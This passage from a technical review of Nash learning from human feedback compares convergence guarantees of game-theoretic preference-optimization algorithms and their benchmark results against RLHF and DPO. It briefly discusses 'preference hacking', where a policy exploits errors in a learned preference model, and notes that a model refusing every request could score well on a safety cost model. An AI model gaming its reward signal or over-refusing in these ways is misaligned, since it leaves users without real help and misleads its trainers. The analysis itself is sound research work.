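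The length of this burn-in period depends on ε, the smallest probability at the equilibrium, and on how strongly win rates react when the policy is away from equilibrium. An earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique equilibrium and gave a burn-in that grows exponentially with 1/ε. Chen and colleagues reduce this to polynomial growth. For the running example with η = 1, and leaving out the unspecified constants, the earlier formula gives about 10¹³ steps and the new one about 77,000.

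When there are several equilibria, the theorem also shows that the limit is the equilibrium π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π̂₁), where π̂₁ is the starting policy. For example, in the game where D is a paraphrase of A, optimistic multiplicative weights keeps the initial ratio of A's probability to D's.

No single convergence rate holds for all games. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues showing that last-iterate convergence of this and similar algorithms can be arbitrarily slow, even with two actions per player. This is compatible with a linear rate because that rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

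### What full support means for a language model

Both assumptions are very restrictive for a language model, although Chen and colleagues call theirs natural and Liu and colleagues call theirs mild. At an equilibrium with full support, every response has to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, as A, B and C do in the running example.

A language model gives positive probability to every sequence of tokens, including random strings and answers to some other question. If the equilibrium had full support, people would prefer each of these to the equilibrium policy's responses half the time. One consistently bad response is enough to violate the full-support assumption. If we add a response E to the running example that loses to A, B and C 90% of the time, the equilibrium still gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and gives E zero. The assumption also fails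 whenever a single response beats all the others, as happens in any Bradley–Terry model with one highest score.

Removing the bad responses does not always help. With an even number of responses, they can all tie against the equilibrium only if the preference probabilities satisfy an exact equation. For four responses, write m(i, j) for P(i ≻ j) − 1/2. The equation is

m(1,2) · m(3,4) − m(1,3) · m(2,4) + m(1,4) · m(2,3) = 0

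The game with A, B, C and the paraphrase D satisfies this condition because D has exactly the same preference probabilities as A. Probabilities from a learned preference model would almost never satisfy it.

Even if the assumption held, the rate would be useless for a language model. The burn-in bound contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest equilibrium probability. This probability cannot exceed one divided by the number of responses, so with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, ε is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

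The algorithms can still converge when the assumption fails. The identity for the moving magnet requires only a starting policy that gives positive probability to the responses the equilibrium uses. In the game with E, each exact round with τ = 0.1 divides E's probability by about 55 near the equilibrium, while A, B and C continue almost as before. Wang and colleagues state their theorem for any starting policy that gives every response positive probability, without assuming that the equilibrium does the same. None of these results provides a usable rate for games in which the probability of most responses should fall to zero, as it should for a language model.

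## Which methods converge faster or more stably?

Mirror descent drifts outwards on a cycle because each step responds to the opponent's current policy, which changes in the same step. Several newer methods correct for this by measuring win rates against a prediction of the next policy. Optimistic methods predict it from win rates they have already measured. Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, then return to the starting point and use those win rates to take the real step.

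### Damping the rotation

The simplest cyclic game has two strategies per player. Two responses can't form a cycle in the preference game, so the example needs two players with different goals. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Let u and v be the two players' log-odds of showing heads, which are zero at the equilibrium. A mirror-descent step changes a player's log-odds by η times the difference between the win rates of heads and tails. Near the equilibrium, this difference is about v/2 for the first player and −u/2 for the second. With k = η/2, the updates are approximately

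- Mirror descent: u → u + kv and v → v − ku
- Extragradient: u → u + k(v − ku) and v → v − k(u + kv)

Mirror descent multiplies the squared distance u² + v² by 1 + k², so the players spiral outwards. Extragradient multiplies it by 1 − k² + k⁴, which is below 1 when 0 < k < 1. With η = 1, the factor is 1.25 for mirror descent and 0.81 for extragradient.

Suppose the first player shows heads 73% of the time, the second shows heads 50% of the time, and η = 1. Under mirror descent, the second player drops to 39% and the first stays at 73%, because heads and tails currently do equally well for the first player. Under extragradient, the first player responds to the second's trial step to 39% by dropping to 68%. The players' total KL divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.120 to 0.147 under mirror descent but falls to 0.099 under extragradient.

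When η is small, optimistic updates damp the rotation about as strongly as extragradient. They also need only one new set of win rates per step, whereas extragradient needs two.

### ONPO and the average policy

Optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO), from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, applies the optimistic update to the preference game without a KL penalty. The update is the same as optimistic multiplicative weights, with the previous win rates as the forecast. For plain mirror descent, the paper bounds the duality gap of the average policy after T steps by 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy. For ONPO, it proves a bound proportional to 1/T.

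The improvement comes from the forecast error, the difference between the new win rates and the previous ones. Win rates change only because the policy changes, so this error is at most half the total change in the policy's probabilities. The regret bound for optimistic mirror descent also contains a negative term proportional to the squared change in the policy. When η is at most 1/2, this term outweighs the forecast errors, and the total regret stays bounded however long the run lasts.

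The published bound, 4√D/T, is too small when some responses are very rare at the start. Suppose y1 always beats y2 and starts with probability e^(−100), so D is 100. With the theorem's step size of 1/2, the log-odds of y1 rise by 1/4 per step. After 200 steps, y1 has a probability of about e^(−50) and the duality gap is almost 1, but the published bound is 0.2. The standard argument gives about 4D/T for this step size, which is consistent with the example and has the same dependence on T. For three responses and a uniform start, this corrected bound guarantees a duality gap of 0.02 after about 220 steps, while the bound for plain mirror descent guarantees it after about 44,000.

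ONPO trains language models in rounds, as INPO does. Each round collects one batch of comparisons between the current policy's responses and fits two policies to it. One is a provisional policy that generates the next batch, and the other is the starting point for the next round. ONPO therefore needs no more comparisons than INPO, but it trains twice per round. It outputs the last policy, although the 1/T bound covers only the average. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers the last policy, but it relies on the full-support assumption.

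The ONPO paper leaves out the KL penalty because it would add changes in log-probabilities to the forecast error, and the negative term cannot cancel those changes. The paper argues that the closeness term in each step already keeps the policy stable. However, that term limits only the individual steps, so the policy can still move far from μ over many of them.

### One update with two names

EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox apply the extragradient idea to the regularized game. EGPO takes two online mirror-descent steps from the same starting policy πₜ:

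π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃ₜ))

The first line gives the trial policy π̃ₜ, and the second uses win rates against it. In *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) write both steps in the magnetic form. The change of form only rescales the step size, so exact EGPO and exact Nash Mirror Prox are the same algorithm.

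Their published guarantees differ in the step size they allow. For n possible responses, Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update if η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1). With three responses and τ = 0.1, this allows a step size of 0.14, and the bound halves every 49 updates. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, the allowed step is too small to be useful. Tiapkin and colleagues remove the dependence on n. For τ up to 1/2 and any magnetic step size η up to 2, they show that

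**KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1+ητ)^(−T) / (2τ)**

To see why such large steps are possible, take logarithms of the two magnetic updates and combine them. Since π_τ does at least as well as any opponent in the regularized game, this gives

(1+ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) − KL(π̃ₜ ‖ πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ π̃ₜ) + η · E

where

E = [P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ π̃ₜ) − P(π̃ₜ ≻ π̃ₜ)] − [P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) − P(π̃ₜ ≻ πₜ)]

The error E is the change in πₜ₊₁'s advantage over π̃ₜ when the opponent changes from πₜ to π̃ₜ. It is at most half the product of two distances, from πₜ to π̃ₜ and from π̃ₜ to πₜ₊₁. By Pinsker's inequality, E is then at most half the sum of the two KL divergences with minus signs. Those terms cancel the whole error if η is at most 2, which leaves

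KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) / (1+ητ)

In magnetic mirror descent, the error also depends on the distance to the equilibrium, so the step size has to shrink with τ. The table compares the two methods at their largest allowed step sizes.

| τ | Magnetic mirror descent: steps to halve the bound | Extragradient: updates to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1,733 | 35 |
| 0.001 | about 173,000 | 347 |

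An extragradient update requires two sets of win rates, so halving the bound at τ = 0.01 takes about 70 sets. Tiapkin and colleagues count each set as one preference query, but a set contains the exact win rate of every response against a whole policy. Estimating even one of these win rates can take thousands of comparisons.

Both papers also give guarantees for the original game by using a very small penalty. With a uniform μ, Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log n), where ε is the target duality gap. The penalty causes a gap of at most ε/2, and the algorithm runs until its remaining error is also small enough. The number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε at a fixed step size. Once a run with fixed τ reaches that accuracy, it stops approaching the original game's equilibrium, unlike a method that moves the magnet.

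### Noisy win rates and the IPO form of EGPO

Zhou and colleagues also analyse EGPO with estimated win rates. Suppose that the errors average to zero, are independent across responses, and have a spread of at most σ. (Formally, they are sub-Gaussian, so large errors are very rare.) Then the expected KL divergence satisfies

E[KL(π_τ ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1−ητ)^T · KL(π_τ ‖ π₀) + 4σ² · log(3n)/τ

The first term still shrinks geometrically, and noise adds a floor. For three responses and τ = 0.1, lowering the floor to 0.01 requires σ of about 0.011, or roughly 2,200 yes-or-no comparisons for each win rate. The floor grows only with the logarithm of n and doesn't depend on η. Smaller steps would normally average out more of the noise, so the bound is probably pessimistic. The theorem doesn't cover the systematic errors of a learned preference model, because these don't average to zero.

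To implement EGPO, Zhou and colleagues use their generalized IPO loss. For a tabular policy and uniformly sampled pairs, each exact gradient step on this loss is an online mirror-descent step, and EGPO takes two:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights θₜ with the current policy as the opponent. Step to the trial weights.
2. Return to θₜ and compute the gradient of the same loss there, now with opponents sampled from the trial policy. Step to the new weights.

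EGPO avoids the inner minimization that INPO needs in each round, but it has to store a copy of θₜ while using the trial weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on small games with exact updates. EGPO's duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected for geometric convergence. Online IPO 1, which is mirror descent without the trial step, did about as well at larger values of τ. EGPO's advantage was greatest at τ = 0.01, the smallest value in their main comparison. Nash-MD's gap levelled off above zero, and Nash-MD-PG converged only with a strong penalty. Online IPO 2, which takes its pairs from the current policy, did not converge geometrically.

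The running example shows the same dependence on τ. With τ = 0.01 and a step size of 1, each step of online mirror descent near the regularized equilibrium reduces the distance to it by about 0.5%, and each extragradient update reduces it by about 1.5%. With a step size of 3, mirror descent spirals outwards, increasing the distance by 1.5% per step, while extragradient still reduces it by about 7% per update.

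In the language-model experiments, the two best EGPO checkpoints won 56% to 58% of comparisons against the two best online IPO 1 checkpoints after the same number of training epochs. The preference model used to train both methods also judged the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO uses two iterations for each update and suggest looking for a method that needs less data.

### From Nash Mirror Prox to Nash Prox

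In a paper first posted in May 2025, Tiapkin and colleagues also consider policy-gradient training that solves each half-step only approximately. If every log-probability is accurate to within ε̄, up to a shared constant, the final policy's exploitability in the regularized game is at most 4√ε̄/τ. For τ = 0.1 and an exploitability of 0.01, ε̄ has to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The required batch size grows as 1/ε̄², so it would exceed 10¹⁴ responses even before the constants are included. These figures are what the proof requires, not what training needs in practice, but the fast rate for exact updates clearly does not carry over to sampled updates at realistic batch sizes.

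The paper is now called *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and it focuses on online IPO instead of the two-step update. It analyses online IPO as self-play policy gradient with a parametrized policy and sampled data, and proves that the last policy converges with high probability if the regularization satisfies a certain condition. It also finds that self-play can be unstable and adds a proximal step, which gives a method called Nash Prox. The language-model experiments now use Gemma 3 4B instead of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

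The running example shows one way weak regularization can make self-play unstable. Suppose the policy stores one logit per response and is trained with exact self-play gradients. Near the regularized equilibrium, the policy spirals inwards only if the learning rate is below about 32 for τ = 0.1, 7 for τ = 0.01 and 0.7 for τ = 0.001. A learning rate that works well with strong regularization can therefore make the policy spiral away from the equilibrium when regularization is weak.

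The proximal step adds a second penalty, for leaving a target policy πₜ that changes slowly. If training solves the resulting game exactly, the next target is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

This step uses win rates against the new policy itself, so it doesn't need a prediction. Nash Mirror Prox approximates it with its trial policy. By the same argument as before, but without the error E, each exact step divides the KL divergence from π_τ by at least 1 + ητ, for any positive η. With τ = 0, this is the moving-magnet step from MPO and COMAL, and 1/η is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the magnet.

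Self-play within a proximal step has a total penalty strength of τ + 1/η. In the example with τ = 0.001, setting η = 10 raises the strength from 0.001 to 0.101 and the largest stable learning rate from about 0.7 to 37. The added penalty does not change the final equilibrium, because it vanishes once the policy matches the target. A smaller η makes each inner game easier to solve but increases the number of proximal steps.

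Solving every inner game would be expensive, so the practical algorithm in the first version takes one gradient step at a time and lets the target's weights θ̄ follow the policy's weights θ:

θ̄ₜ₊₁ = κ · θₜ + (1−κ) · θ̄ₜ

This approximates one proximal step with about 1/κ gradient steps. Nash-EMA-PG also averages weights, but it uses the averaged network as the opponent, whereas this method samples both responses from the current policy and uses the averaged network only for a penalty.

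In the first version's synthetic tests, the preference table changed with the prompt, and a neural network had to learn the policy. After 500 steps, the method was no better than online IPO. From about 1,000 steps, a version that gradually slowed the target reached lower exploitability than every other method tested, and its lead grew over longer runs. EGPO's two-step update did not stabilize training enough in this setting, and online DPO diverged.

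On a language model, the full method won 53.8% of comparisons against the same method without the target penalty, with an uncertainty of 1.2 points. The two differ only in this penalty, so the comparison isolates its effect better than comparisons between different algorithms. The improvement is small, and a win rate against one opponent doesn't measure how close either policy is to equilibrium.

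### Conversations with several turns

Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), an algorithm by Shani and colleagues, extends the game to whole conversations. At each turn, the policy writes a reply based on the conversation so far, and the user's response leads to the next state. The preference model compares two conversations only at the end. For example, a clarifying question may be worse than an immediate answer when judged alone but lead to a better conversation.

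MTPO therefore updates each reply using its Q-value, which is the expected final payoff if both players continue with their current policies. Without the KL penalties, the Q-value is the probability that the finished conversation beats one from the opponent. MTPO applies the online mirror-descent update at every turn, with the Q-value in place of the win rate.

MTPO's policies converge to an equilibrium, but the proven rate depends on 1/μ_min, which makes the bound uninformative for language models. The algorithm may converge faster than the bound guarantees. Q-values are also harder to estimate than win rates, because each estimate requires finishing the conversation. The ONPO paper describes an optimistic multi-turn version but leaves its implementation to future work.

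### When preferences are close to a reward model

The rates so far allow for any preference table. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, posted in June 2026, gives a faster rate when a single score explains most of the preferences. Let δ be the smallest number for which some scores f satisfy

| P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − [f(y) − f(y')] | ≤ δ for every pair

In the running example, δ is 0.2, because the three margins around the cycle sum to 0.6 and the best scores spread that sum evenly among them. In the Bradley–Terry example with scores 0, ln 9 and ln 2, δ is about 0.03 rather than zero, because the logistic function that converts score differences to win probabilities is curved.

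The paper's mirror-descent algorithm also looks ahead. It first computes the exact best response to the current policy and then takes a magnetic step against that best response. With the largest step size the theorem allows, each iteration divides the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at least

1 + (τ/δ)²

In the running example, this halves the bound about every 3 iterations at τ = 0.1 and every 278 at τ = 0.01. The extragradient bound is better when τ is below 2δ², which is 0.08 here. If δ were 0.02, the new bound would be better for any τ above 0.0008.

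When τ is greater than δ, the algorithm doesn't need the penalty for leaving the current policy. Without the penalty, it repeatedly substitutes the current policy into the fixed-point equation, and each substitution multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most δ/τ. Vojnović's theorem guarantees convergence for τ above 1/2. The new result lowers this threshold to 0.2 for the running example and to about 0.03 for the Bradley–Terry example.

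When preferences are close to a score model, the first substitution, starting from μ, gives approximately the RLHF solution with each response's win rate against μ as its reward. The second adds the main correction for cyclic preferences. Later substitutions change the result much less, which suggests a few rounds may be enough in such cases.

Engineers have to know δ to choose the fast step size, though, and δ depends on the worst case, so one strongly cyclic set of three responses can make it large even if a language model almost never produces those responses. The step with both penalties also leads to a geometric mixture that is hard to sample from.

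### Solving the game without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) presents a method that solves a small game for each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method draws N responses from μ and uses a preference model to compare every pair, which takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 2,016 for N = 64. It then computes an equilibrium over the N responses and samples the answer from it.

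One version, Best-of-Nash, solves a linear program. The other, Nash Mirror Descent, runs optimistic mirror descent and returns the average policy. This average is easy to store because it is only a list of N probabilities, so the method does not need last-iterate convergence. The final policy also stays near μ without an explicit penalty, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the N samples. Each response's final probability is therefore at most N times its probability under μ, so the KL divergence from μ is at most log N.

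The guarantee depends on the preference model's accuracy. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from μ, and let C be 1/μ_min. With enough samples, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC, and Nash Mirror Descent has a gap of at most 5εC. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the product εC by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A preference model with a low average error can still make a large mistake on a rare pair, and that mistake may change which response is best. For a language model, C is so large that the bound is uninformative unless the preference model is almost perfect.

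The experiments used 100 prompts from each of three datasets and 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model. A separate language model compared the answers with reference answers, and draws counted as half a win. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Nash Mirror Descent came within about two percentage points of these win rates. On summarization, both methods roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. Neither method requires training, but both have to generate and compare dozens of responses for every prompt and cannot find good responses that μ almost never produces.

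### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "regularized" means the equilibrium with a fixed penalty τ, and "original" means the equilibrium without one. T is the number of updates, and "geometric" means the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per update. "Exact" preferences are true win rates without sampling error.

| Algorithm | Target | Policy covered | Proven rate | Preferences | Policy type |
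|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | original | average | 1/√T | exact | tabular |
| Nash-MD | regularized | last | 1/T | exact | tabular |
| Online IPO, 2024 analysis | regularized | stationary point | none | exact | tabular |
| Online IPO, current analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues | regularized | last | high-probability convergence, under a condition on regularization | noisy | parametrized |
| INPO | regularized | last; average | 1/T; 1/√T | exact | tabular |
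| ENPO | regularized | average or best | 1/√T, up to logarithms | noisy | general policy class |
| MPO, fixed magnet | regularized | last | geometric, slows as τ² | exact | tabular |
| MPO and COMAL, moving magnet | original | last | converges, no rate | exact | tabular |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | original | last | geometric after a burn-in, with full support | exact | tabular |
| ONPO | original | average | 1/T | exact | tabular |
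| EGPO | regularized | last | geometric, plus a floor if noisy | exact or noisy | tabular |
| Nash Mirror Prox | regularized | last | geometric, slows as τ | exact | tabular |
| Nash Prox, exact proximal steps | regularized | last | geometric for any step size | exact | tabular |
| MTPO | regularized, several turns | last | depends on 1/μ_min | exact | tabular |
| Mirror descent from the Markov-chain paper | regularized | last | geometric, depends on τ/δ | exact | tabular |
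| Best-of-Nash | original | computed directly | gap of at most 3εC | imperfect model | list of N responses |
| Nash Mirror Descent | original | average | gap of at most 5εC | imperfect model | list of N responses |

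## How do the methods compare with RLHF and DPO?

The guarantees mostly apply to exact updates, which no version that trains a language model uses. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether NLHF produces better models than RLHF or DPO. The first experiments used short summaries and policies with 770 million parameters, and later ones used chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. Methods that seek an equilibrium usually performed better. But most comparisons changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the gains.

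### The first summarization study

Munos and colleagues started every policy from the same fine-tuned summarizer, which also served as μ. They used 92,820 human comparisons of summaries to train a reward model for RLHF and a preference model for the Nash methods, each with 3 billion parameters. On test comparisons, the preference model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

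The table shows how often the policy in each row won.

| Policy | against μ | against RLHF | against self-play | against best response to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% | 85.2% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
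| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| Best response to μ (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | – |

Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other policies in the study. With β = 0.25 or 0.5, it was level with RLHF and self-play, within the margin of error. RLHF had the highest win rate over the starting model μ (99.0%, compared with 98.2% for the best Nash-MD policy), but the best Nash-MD policy beat RLHF 59.8% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the two win rates over μ would predict 36%, though small sampling errors change this prediction a lot when win rates are close to 100%. Win rates near 100% over a weak starting model are therefore a poor guide to which of two strong policies is better.

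PaLM 2's majority preferences put the 14 policies in a consistent order, except for RLHF, self-play, Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.5 and one Nash-EMA-PG policy. These four form cycles, but no majority within the cycles exceeds 51.2%, so they could be sampling noise. The study therefore gives no clear sign of the cycles that motivated NLHF, at least at the level of whole policies.

Munos and colleagues say they aimed to show how NLHF works in practice, not to establish that it is superior. They note that RLHF and NLHF rely on different learned models, whose quality affects the result. They also used one set of hyperparameters for all the Nash methods instead of tuning each.

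RLHF also used a different penalty coefficient, τ = 0.05, from the Nash methods, which used τ = 0.008. These values aren't directly comparable because RLHF weighs the penalty against a Bradley–Terry score, while the Nash methods weigh it against a win rate. For a response with even odds, a rise of 10 percentage points in win rate corresponds to a log-ratio of 12.5 at τ = 0.008. The same improvement raises the Bradley–Terry score by about 0.41, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 8.1 at τ = 0.05. By this measure, the penalty on RLHF was about one and a half times as strong. A fairer test would compare policies at the same KL divergence from μ.

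### Why the best response to μ did badly

The last row of the table is surprising because its policy was trained specifically to beat μ, yet it beat μ less often than the other policies shown. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy exploited errors in the preference model by overfitting to one opponent. However, the policy's win rate over μ was 93.3% according to the training preference model and 94.3% according to PaLM 2, whereas preference hacking should make the first figure high and the second lower.

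On the training preference model, Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 scored 98.6% against μ. The paper labels these scores as regularized preferences, and the true best response to μ has the highest possible regularized preference over μ. So the run had probably not reached the best response after 10,000 steps.

A likely reason is that the training signal weakens once a policy beats its opponent almost every time. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and two responses score 4 and 5 points above a typical response from μ. They beat that response 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. Against a response that also scores 4, they win 50% and 73% of the time, a difference of 23 percentage points. An opponent that improves along with the policy therefore gives a signal about twenty times as strong in this example, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

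Reward-model RLHF doesn't have this problem, because the difference between the two scores is always 1. This may help explain why RLHF had the highest win rate over μ. It also means that better results from self-play than from a fixed opponent are not, by themselves, evidence for the equilibrium objective.

### The second study, with each method tuned

Calandriello and colleagues used policies, reward models and preference models of the same sizes, but trained and tested the policies on news articles from the XSum dataset. They tuned each method separately and ran it with three random seeds. PaLM 2 again judged the summaries. SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, resembles DPO but uses a loss that becomes zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. All the methods in the table except RL sampled fresh responses during training and used the same kind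 of preference model.

| Policy | against RL | against Nash-MD-PG | against online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SLiC | 72.8% | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 52.0% | – |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | – | 48.0% |

The standard deviation across seeds ranged from about 0.4 to 4.1 points, so Nash-MD-PG, online DPO and SLiC performed about equally well, as did online IPO and IPO-MD.

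The win rates over RL are hard to interpret because Calandriello and colleagues chose the RL baseline from far fewer candidates than they did for the other methods. For RL, they tried six values of τ and chose the one that performed best against μ after 10,000 steps. For the other methods, they tried five values of τ and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, which gave 75 candidates each for online IPO, online DPO and SLiC. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD had 150 each because the search also covered two values of β. For each of these methods, they selected the candidate that did best against the RL baseline.

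Repeating the training with new seeds and testing on different prompts removes some of the luck from this selection, but not the advantage of up to three times as much training. The methods that train on preferences also generate two responses per prompt, while RL generates one. A tuned 30,000-step RL run could have narrowed the gap considerably.

The shorter RL run does not affect the comparison with Nash-MD-PG, but tuning may have. The smallest τ in the search was 0.1, more than twelve times the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues had selected for Nash-MD-PG. If both papers measure the penalty on the same scale, the search included no values near the one that had worked before.

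The equilibrium objective also can't explain why online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time. Online IPO has the same average gradient as Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, and the small β used here changes where Nash-MD-PG converges only slightly. The difference must come from how the two methods learn from samples or from their settings. Online IPO's gradients are less noisy because it computes them for both responses. Online DPO generally has a different target policy, yet it performed as well as Nash-MD-PG.

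Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. Consistent with this, no other method in the table beat online IPO. However, an untested opponent could still beat online IPO, and the choice of τ is another reason for doubt.

The selected τ for online IPO was 1. At the exact regularized equilibrium, this makes each response at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as it is under μ, so the policy's win rate against any opponent is at most 2.7 times that of μ. If online IPO had reached this equilibrium, its 79.1% win rate against RL would require μ to beat RL at least 29% of the time. In the study by Munos and colleagues, μ beat an RLHF baseline from a similar protocol only 1% of the time.

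The code may measure the penalty on a different scale, for example by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, or the evaluation may have sampled at a lower temperature. If neither is true, the trained policy was far from the equilibrium for τ = 1. In any case, its high win rate does not show that it reached that equilibrium.

### INPO on chat models

Zhang and colleagues tested INPO on general chat, using a fine-tuned version of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. They ran INPO for three rounds and compared it with SPPO and iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons in every round but keeps the DPO loss. A learned model, called the oracle, labeled the training pairs. For INPO and iterative DPO, the oracle was either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model. SPPO used only the preference model.

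Three benchmarks measure the results:

- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and a statistical adjustment estimates the win rate if both answers had the same length.
- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The reported win rate has no length adjustment.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10.

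| Model | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

With the preference model, INPO beat the better of the two baselines by 9.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. With 805 and 500 questions respectively, the standard errors are roughly 1.7 and 2.2 points, so these gains are too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. Response length cannot explain the whole improvement either, because INPO also did better on the length-controlled score.

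INPO may have been tuned more thoroughly than iterative DPO and SPPO. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but describe no similar search for the other two methods, which they implemented from published descriptions and code.

The gain was smaller when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Iterative DPO scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval and 37.1 on Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 39.2 and 37.9, and INPO scored 41.8 and 42.5. INPO's lead over SPPO on AlpacaEval fell from 9.8 points to 2.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training leaves less room for improvement.

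Six academic benchmarks also tested whether fine-tuning damaged other abilities. INPO raised the first starting model's average score from 55.5 to 60.0, while iterative DPO reached 58.8 and SPPO reached 59.5. Most of INPO's increase came from following explicit instructions, avoiding common falsehoods and solving school mathematics problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 30.2 to 28.9.

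Starting from the Instruct model, INPO changed the average only from 57.8 to 57.9. But its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format, fell from 47.6 to 42.6. Iterative DPO and SPPO also lowered that score, to 41.5 and 43.0 respectively, so the loss is not specific to the equilibrium objective. The preference oracle may favor answers that read well over answers that meet every formal requirement.

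### MPO, ONPO and later methods

Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on safety, using a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They trained it on prompts from two safety datasets, divided equally among three rounds of self-play. A separately released cost model scored the responses, giving safer ones lower scores. GPT-4o also compared each policy with the starting model. In the table, ties count as half a win.

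| Policy | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | GPT-4o win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | 50% |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 65.1% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 79.6% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 85.0% |
| MPO without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 57.2% |

The version without self-play saw as many prompts as all three rounds together but did only about as well as the first round. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the opponent, and argue that self-play is necessary when training on general preferences. The fading signal described above could produce the same result without overfitting. MPO normally updates the opponent and the magnet together, so if the version without self-play kept both fixed, it was also more tightly constrained to stay near the starting model.

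The GPT-4o results rank the three rounds of MPO in the same order as the cost model does. This is a useful check because a model that refused every request would probably have a very low cost.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for general chat on 30,000 prompts over four rounds. Scores on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark designed to track human ratings of chat models, rose over the rounds. The average on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six harder academic tests, rose only from 33.16 to 33.95. The largest gain was on difficult reasoning tasks, from 48.5 to 51.4, while the score on a test of reasoning over long stories fell from 42.3 to 40.9. Repeated self-play seems to have preserved most of the model's knowledge and skills, but it added little to them.

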